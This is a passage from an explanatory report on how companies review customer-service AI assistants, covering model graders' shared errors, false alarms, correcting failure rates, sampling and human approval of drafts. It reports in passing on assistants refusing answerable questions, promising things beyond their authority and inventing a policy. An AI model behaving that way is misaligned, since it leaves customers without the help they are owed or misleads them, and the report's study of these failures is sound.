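Nubank also gave the instructions for E1 to seven models and measured each pair's agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With the short instructions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0 because the smaller model gave every example the same verdict. After tuning, their kappa was 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95.

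The longer instructions made the verdicts more consistent. But if the instructions contain a mistake, models that follow them closely will all repeat it. For example, Nubank's address check passes any conversation in which the customer confirms the address on file. If that address lacks an apartment number, all seven models could pass the conversation and the card could still go missing.

All seven models also came from OpenAI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

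Using newer models or models from different developers doesn't remove the problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a different kind of model that returns only probabilities. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the other graders gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, when independent mistakes would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated these mistakes.

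The mistakes that model graders share can all lean in one direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model graders and two clinicians judged 50 answers, and all four graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5, for example, was too lenient on 16 answers and too strict on one. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model graders agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did in scoring how comprehensive legal analyses were, but each grader's scores correlated only weakly with the human consensus.

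A second or third grader adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose there are 2,000 bad answers and each of three graders misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only about two answers. If they all miss the same ones, 200 bad answers will get through, and the company will have paid for two extra graders that caught nothing more.

### Most flags can be false alarms

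Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 2% are bad, and a grader is right 90% of the time on both good and bad answers. The grader flags 1,800 of the 2,000 bad answers and 9,800 of the 98,000 good ones, so only 15.5% of the 11,600 flagged answers are bad.

At three minutes each, reading the flagged answers takes 580 hours a day. Reviewers find a bad answer for about every 19 minutes of reading, compared with 150 minutes in a random sample, but few companies have 580 hours a day for this work. Bad answers also take longer to find as the assistant improves. If only 0.2% of answers are bad, the same grader still flags 10,160 a day, and fewer than 2% of those are bad.

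MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and students, had this problem. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the company's graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second model could not confirm 94% of them. When the team checked 4,002 flags on a set of invented test conversations, only 24 were correct.

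The company then changed the instructions to have graders fail only clear and serious problems, and chose the best model for each grader. For many graders, it also ran the same model up to five times and raised a flag only if every run returned a fail. On the same test conversations, flags fell to 88, of which 43 were correct. The graders also caught all 570 severe failures the team had invented as a safeguard.

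Those severe failures were deliberately obvious, so the result doesn't show how many subtle ones the stricter rule misses. If each run catches 90% of bad answers and the runs are independent, all five runs will flag the same bad answer only 59% of the time. MagicSchool accepts this trade-off because its graders help staff decide what to fix, while separate software monitors live chats for danger. A bank that relied on its graders to find wrongly promised refunds might prefer more false alarms.

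### Correcting a measured failure rate

In the example with 100,000 answers, a manager who took the grader's score at face value would report a failure rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate. A formula can correct this:

true failure rate = (*m* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*)

Here *m* is the share of all answers that the grader flags, *a* is the share of good answers it flags by mistake, and *c* is the share of bad answers it catches. In the example, (0.116 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02, or 2%.

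*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from a 1978 method for medical screening tests. It recommends estimating *a* and *c* from answers that people have labelled, and reporting an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both those estimates and the grader's score.

That uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. With the same 11.6% flag rate, the estimated failure rate would be 0.8% if the grader's false-alarm rate were 11% instead of 10%, and 3.2% if it were 9%.

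Suppose experts label 1,000 random answers. The company can use these labels alone to estimate the 2% failure rate, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. If it instead uses them only to measure the grader's error rates, and then applies the formula to all 100,000 answers, the margin is about 2.3 points, so using the grader this way makes the estimate less precise.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) discusses a method that uses the labels more efficiently. It starts with the failure rate that the experts found, then adjusts it if the grader flags a different share of their sample than of all the answers. In this example, the method narrows the experts' margin of error by only about 6%. If 30% of the answers were bad, it would narrow the margin by more than a third, from 2.8 points to 1.8. A grader that is right 90% of the time is therefore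 much more useful for finding rare failures than for counting them.

The correction can also mislead a company that compares two versions of its assistant. Suppose the old version gives 2% bad answers and the new one gives 1%. The new version also writes longer replies, and the grader wrongly flags 13% of its good answers, compared with 10% for the old version. If the company corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on the old version, the new version appears to give 4.7% bad answers, and the company would reject it even though it halved the rate of bad answers.

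Fiedler found such a reversal in a test on biology questions, where a shared correction made the better model look confidently worse. He recommends measuring and reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model. The mix of cases also matters. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores exceeded 100% because the error rates were measured on harder examples than the scores were.

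Human checks of randomly chosen answers protect against these problems. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested an estimate that combines such checks with graders' scores. The estimate stayed valid even when the graders were biased or made the same mistakes as each other, because its validity depends on the random checks. The graders' scores are used only to reduce the number of human labels needed.

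### The case for grading every conversation

Firms that sell support software emphasize the conversations nobody reads. Google Cloud says manual review often covers less than 1% of conversations, and that its product can raise coverage to 100% and "eliminate random sampling". The software company Decagon makes a similar claim for its monitoring system in *Designing layered guardrails for reliable AI agents* (Bae, 2025). Sierra's *Who monitors the monitors?* describes graders that review every conversation and give a reason for each flag. Sierra tests the graders' definitions on conversations its team has labelled.

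Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* gives the fullest argument for having a model grade conversations. At companies that used Fin's satisfaction surveys, customers received one after 39% of conversations and answered 21% of those, so only 8% of conversations got a rating. A model can grade the other 92% too, including conversations the assistant finished alone and staff would otherwise never see.

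Graders can check every answer, which is a good argument for using them, especially to find errors no one has flagged. If ten customers in 100,000 get the same dangerous answer, a grader that catches 90% of bad answers should flag about nine, while a random sample of 500 would probably include none.

It is a poor argument for eliminating random sampling. The grader in the example misses 200 bad answers a day, mixed in with the 88,200 good ones it also passes. Staff who read only the flagged answers will never see those 200. Nubank's and MagicSchool's results also suggest that many graders fall well short of 90%.

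Fin did check its score against ratings of 2,000 conversations by experienced support staff. The grader's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.8, but a single F-score doesn't give the two error rates needed for the correction. Fin's grader also rated its assistant's conversations higher than customers did. Fin suggests that customers judge bots too harshly. That may be true, but a grader biased towards model-written text would produce the same result. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models preferred their own outputs. Having experts rate replies without knowing who wrote them could help separate the two explanations.

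Simpler software sometimes finds errors better than a model grader does. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested ways to find simulated conversations in which an assistant wrongly reported success. When each method was allowed to flag 10% of the conversations, a small program trained on word patterns found 72% of these false reports. The best model grader found 13%, barely more than the 10% that random flagging would find. About half of the small program's flags were still wrong.

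### What people still have to label

A person has to define a good answer for the grader, and that definition can change suddenly. If Nubank began to deliver cards to parcel lockers, its address grader might fail correct conversations because the grader's instructions require a street and number, a city, a state and a postal code. Someone who knew the new policy would have to label fresh examples and correct the instructions.

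A grader can also become less accurate even if nobody changes it. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift", a loss of agreement with people as customers ask about new things or policies change. Changes to the underlying model can have a more sudden effect. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade to one grader's model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in one day. Staff had to investigate to confirm that the product itself hadn't become worse.

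Some graders prove almost useless when tested. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that a grader in use at a telecom service agreed with people barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.04.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, had a similar experience with graders for assistants that answer customers on behalf of businesses. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) scores the graders by subtracting their false-alarm rate from the share of real failures they caught. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. After more than a year in use, Meta's graders scored −0.022 at detecting failures caused by the assistant itself, although tests of their individual parts had all looked acceptable. After repeated human audits and corrections,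 the score rose to 0.55.

Luo and Gao advise remeasuring a grader's error rates after any change to the product, the customers' questions, the labelling guidelines, or the grader's instructions or model. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that adds about 300 human labels a week and retunes its graders when their agreement with people falls. At three minutes each, 300 labels take 15 hours a week, or 45 hours if three people label every example, as they do at Nubank. That work doesn't grow with the number of conversations, but each new product or language needs its own examples.

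Human labels also need checking. At Meta, reviewers working alone were right 67.9% of the time about whether one assistant had completed the customer's task, compared with 75.6% for the grader. Accuracy was highest when a person and the grader judged each conversation independently and disagreements went to a more skilled reviewer, who could see both verdicts and the grader's reasons. This raised accuracy to 82.1% for that assistant and to 81.7% for a second, where the person and the grader had each scored 75.0%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error for these figures, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

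## One retailer at three volumes: the four reviews compared on failures, cost and growth

Checking documents, testing limits, writing handoff notes and reading samples all draw on the same limited staff time. The table shows which failures each review can catch and the case or test that best supports each judgment.

| Failure | Source review | Boundary review | Handoff review | Sampling review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
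| Wrong or contradictory source | Usually caught: Air Canada's two fare texts | Sometimes caught: Air Canada, if a test asks about claims after travel | Sometimes caught: the trading platform, where staff mark rules that misled the assistant | Sometimes caught: Air Canada, if the reviewer knows the fare rule |
| Sound source, wrong conclusion | Missed: MyCity's page on tips was correct | Usually caught: MyCity, with a lawyer's known answers | Sometimes caught: Taobao's incomplete refund | Usually caught: GOV.UK Chat's partial answers |
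| Answer that nothing supports | Missed: Cursor's device rule first appeared in an email | Sometimes caught: Cursor, if a tester invents a fault | Missed: Cursor's email expressed no doubt | Sometimes caught: Cursor, if the reviewer knows the rule is false |
| Promise or action beyond authority | Missed: the Chevrolet dealer's one-dollar car | Usually caught: τ²-Bench, where fixed checks found all 11 forbidden changes | Missed: the Chevrolet chatbot simply agreed | Sometimes caught: broken rules behind correct records in simulated airline chats |
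| Needless refusal | Sometimes caught: conflicting texts that raised refusals in a test | Sometimes caught: JourneyBench, which accepted an over-strict outage rule | Sometimes caught: Taobao requests that only staff could solve | Usually caught: MyCity's 23 failures on 48 answerable questions |
| Late, needless or missing handoff | Missed: Taobao's late handoffs had no cause in the documents | Sometimes caught: the test of a three-request rule | Sometimes caught: Taobao's late handoffs, but not its missing ones | Sometimes caught: Taobao's poorly rated chats without a handoff |

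Most of these judgments rest on a single case, and they depend on careful review. Those in the sampling column also depend on a fault recurring until it turns up in a sample.

None of the four reviews usually catches an answer that nothing supports. Boundary tests and sampling each catch such answers only sometimes, so a company that fears its assistant will invent a rule, as Cursor's did about devices, needs both. The table marks no failure as "missed" for sampling, but the number of customers who receive a faulty answer before reviewers find it depends on the volume.

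### Staff hours at three volumes

This comparison uses an invented retailer whose assistant draws on 2,000 documents and follows 40 rules. The retailer changes 100 documents a month. The assistant hands 15% of its conversations to staff. Reviewers read 200 sampled answers a day and spend three minutes on each. To keep the arithmetic simple, each conversation contains one answer.

Suppose each document's owner rereads it twice a year, taking five minutes each time, and spends half an hour on each change. Source review then takes 933 hours a year, or 2.6 a day. Boundary review for 40 rules takes about 266 hours in the first year, or 0.7 a day, at the rates used in the discussion of Cursor. Wang and colleagues report that the average Taobao chat lasted 462 seconds, which is a realistic length for a handoff. Staff might spend another minute noting why the assistant failed.

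| Staff hours per day | 1,000 conversations | 10,000 conversations | 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Boundary review | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Handoffs: helping the customer | 19 | 193 | 1,925 |
| Handoffs: writing notes | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| Sampling review | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 231 | 2,188 |

Handoffs account for nearly all the growth in hours. Staff spend most of that time on ordinary customer service, and only the notes are extra work for review. At the top volume, writing full notes for one handoff in ten would cut note-writing from 250 hours to 25 and still produce 1,500 notes a day.

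The 1,925 hours are a rough figure. Taobao's workers handled several chats at once, so a chat may take less staff time than its length suggests. But the retailer also needs some spare staff to keep queues short, as the queueing formula shows.

### How many customers a fault reaches

Sampling 200 answers takes ten hours a day at every volume, but it protects customers much less as the volume grows. If one answer in 1,000 contains the same fault, reviewers who read 200 answers a day will first see it after five days on average, whatever the volume. By then about 5 customers have received it at the lowest volume, 50 at the middle one and 500 at the highest.

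The fault's frequency doesn't affect these numbers. If a share *f* of answers contains the fault, the assistant gives *V* answers a day and reviewers read *n* of them, the fault reaches *fV* customers a day. Reviewers first see it after 1/(*fn*) days on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of customers affected:

*fV* × 1/(*fn*) = *V*/*n*

A fault that is ten times rarer takes 50 days to find instead of five, but it also reaches a tenth as many customers each day. The only thing that matters is the share of answers that reviewers read. Sampling a fixed 2% therefore holds the number near 50 at every volume:

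| Conversations per day | 200 answers a day: customers affected | 2% of answers: customers affected | 2% of answers: days until found | 2% of answers: hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 50 | 0.5 | 100 |

These are averages, and an unlucky retailer can do much worse. At the top volume, with reviewers reading 200 answers a day, there is about a 5% chance that a fault reaches 1,500 customers before anyone reads an example. Once someone does, each day it takes to fix the fault adds another 100 customers.

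The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise the fault every time they see it. If they recognise it only one time in three, the average rises from 500 customers to 1,500.

### When a person approves every draft

The retailer could instead have staff approve each answer before the customer sees it. At three minutes per draft, this would take 50, 500 or 5,000 hours a day at the three volumes. At the top volume, that is more than twice the total for all four reviews, including the time spent helping customers after a handoff. Reviewers could then stop a fault before it reaches any customer, but only if they notice it.

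Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss errors in AI drafts. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four contained errors, such as outdated vaccination guidance or advice that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Each error got past at least 65% of the doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

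Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. A company therefore can't assume that a reviewer who edited a draft also checked it.

People catch some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and people who liked AI missed more errors.

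Wrong AI suggestions mislead experts too, though less than they mislead novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. Training in AI doesn't prevent such errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a study of 44 doctors who had each completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received flawed advice in half of their cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice.

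These results apply only partly to customer service. Diagnosis is harder than checking a return deadline, and the doctors had no real patients to worry about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A support reviewer with the returns policy on the screen is like the people who caught 82% of the wrong digits, while one who has to work out whether two policies together allow a refund is closer to those who caught 31%.

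Errors were also far more common in the experiments than they are in a good assistant's answers. Four of the 18 medical drafts were wrong, as were four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored each person. Someone who sees one wrong draft in 50 will probably become less alert. A reasonable guess is that support reviewers would miss between a fifth and two thirds of wrong drafts.

### Drafts in real support work

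Alibaba tried AI-drafted replies in early 2024, before its trial of an assistant that wrote to customers directly. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 2,895 randomly chosen workers who received drafts with 3,045 who did not. A worker could send a draft with one click, edit it or ignore it. Workers sent drafts unedited about three times as often as they edited them, and one-click sending became more common over the four weeks. Workers with lower previous ratings tended to use the drafts more.

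The trial didn't measure how many drafts were wrong, so the workers may often have been right to send them unedited. Access to drafts raised customers' ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale and had no clear effect on repeat contacts. But among the best-rated fifth of workers, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. These workers took longer to reply in chats, which suggests the drafts disrupted a routine that already worked well.

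The assistant that wrote to customers directly lowered ratings by 0.412 points but shortened chats by about 15%. Giving workers access to drafts shortened chats by only 1.1%, or about five seconds. The comparison is rough because the two trials covered different problems and different workers. It still suggests that keeping a person in charge of every message protects customer satisfaction but loses most of the time savings.

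Drafts can add work. At a New York health system, 75 healthcare workers used only 19.4% of the drafts they received, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

At Citizens Advice, a British charity, supervisors check every draft from an AI tool called Caddy before an adviser uses it. DSIT's *Caddy*, a page from Britain's technology department, reports that supervisors approved 80% of drafts without revision, and that writing and checking a draft took about four minutes in total. Stanford Law School reports that responses previously took ten minutes, and treats the 80% as the share of correct answers. But the approval rate equals accuracy only if supervisors make no mistakes. If 30% of drafts were wrong and supervisors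 caught two thirds of those, they would also approve 80%, and one in eight approved drafts would be wrong.

To check whether reviewers catch errors, the consulting firm BCG recommends occasionally inserting a deliberate mistake and telling reviewers when they miss it. It also suggests comparing the share of answers that reviewers reject with the error rate found in testing. If tests found errors in 20% of answers but reviewers reject only 5%, the reviewers are probably approving wrong answers.

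Warnings may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors evaluated cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of each piece of advice. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. If errors were rarer, most red lights might be false alarms, as with a model grader like Nubank's, and reviewers could learn to ignore them.

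### When approval is worth the money

Suppose 2% of the retailer's drafts are wrong and reviewers cost $40 an hour. Checking a draft for three minutes costs $2, and one draft in 50 is wrong, so the retailer spends $100 on review for every wrong draft. Each error stopped costs $125 if reviewers catch 80% of them, and $300 if they catch a third. These costs don't change with volume. At either catch rate, approval saves money if a wrong answer about a stolen card costs $500, but loses money if a wrong answer about delivery costs $20.

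How long to spend on each draft also depends on the harm. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of still not having found an error falls exponentially with time. Let *κ* be the average time needed to find an error that is there, *R* the time needed to repair it, and *c* the cost of missing it, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of wrong drafts, *q*, is above a threshold:

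*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†).

Suppose an error takes three minutes to find and two to repair. At $40 an hour, a $20 error equals 30 minutes of work, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 3/28 of drafts, or 10.7%, are wrong. If 2% are wrong, the retailer shouldn't check them. A $500 error equals 750 minutes of work, which lowers the threshold to 0.4%. At the same 2% error rate, a reviewer should then spend 4.8 minutes on each draft and would catch about 80% of the errors.

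In this model, if the assistant improves so that only 1% of its drafts are wrong, the best checking time falls to about 2.7 minutes, but 0.4% of drafts still reach customers with an error. The improvement saves the reviewer time but doesn't benefit customers until the error rate falls below the threshold.

Reviewers must also know the error rate, because underestimating it can lead them to miss errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer check drafts that another AI had written from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may respond differently, but the doctors' trust in their drafts suggests that they can make the same mistake.

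### What a bad experience costs

A wrong answer can also put customers off the assistant. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after it had failed to help them. Only 7% had used a chatbot in their latest contact with customer service, though 49% said they would have used one if the company had provided it.

At the top volume, the fault reaches about 500 of the retailer's customers before reviewers find it. If all those customers notice it and act as Gartner's respondents said they would, about 365 will avoid the assistant next time. Staff would have handled 15% of their conversations anyway, but one further contact from each of the 365 would still add about 40 hours of staff work. At the lowest volume, the same fault would add less than half an hour.

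These are probably overestimates, because people don't always do what they tell a survey, and they may return to the chatbot if the phone queue is long. The survey is also better evidence about failures that customers notice, such as a needless refusal or having no way to reach a person, than about unflagged errors.

Gartner advises companies to put "reliability over reach" by starting with the problems that a chatbot reliably solves. But a narrower assistant hands over more conversations, and at the top volume, each extra percentage point of handoffs adds 1,000 conversations and about 128 staff hours a day. Easy access to a person may win over reluctant customers, though. When Gartner asked people unwilling to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a person.

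### Where an extra hour does the most good

The best number of answers to sample depends on both volume and harm. Suppose one new fault appears each month, and each customer it reaches costs the retailer *H* dollars. Reading *n* answers a day costs $60*n* a month at $40 an hour, while the fault costs *HV*/*n*. The total is lowest when

*n* = √(*HV*/60)

| Conversations per day | Each wrong answer costs $20 | Each wrong answer costs $500 |
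|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 answers (0.9 hours) | 91 answers (4.6 hours) |
| 10,000 | 58 answers (2.9 hours) | 289 answers (14 hours) |
| 100,000 | 183 answers (9.1 hours) | 913 answers (46 hours) |

When volume grows tenfold, the best sample size grows only about threefold. At the top volume, 200 answers a day is too few if mistakes are serious, but a fixed 2%, or 2,000 answers, is too many even if each mistake costs $500. If reviewers recognise only a third of the faults they read, the best sample is about 1.7 times as large. The smallest samples in the table would measure average accuracy poorly, which is a good reason to read more than 18 answers a day.

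Preventing a fault is often a better use of time than reading more answers. If reviewers already read 200 answers a day, an extra hour each day, or 30 hours a month, lets them read 220, and each fault reaches 9% fewer customers. An hour of source or boundary review therefore does more good than an hour of extra sampling if it has more than about a 0.3% chance of preventing that month's fault. The chance can easily be higher than that at a retailer with preset replies that nobody has read in years, or refund limits that nobody has tested. It falls once reviewers have fixed the obvious problems.

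At 1,000 conversations a day, one hour is also enough to approve 20 drafts. If 2% of questions concern something as serious as a stolen card, that covers all of them. At 100,000 a day, covering the same share of questions takes 100 hours a day. This is still worthwhile if each error costs $500, but the retailer would have to hire about 13 people.

At that volume, an hour spent reading handoff notes could save even more. Suppose the notes show that a missing page about exchanges causes one handoff in 15. If the retailer writes the page and the assistant then answers those questions correctly, staff save about 128 hours a day. At a retailer with 1,000 conversations a day, the same change would save little more than an hour a day.
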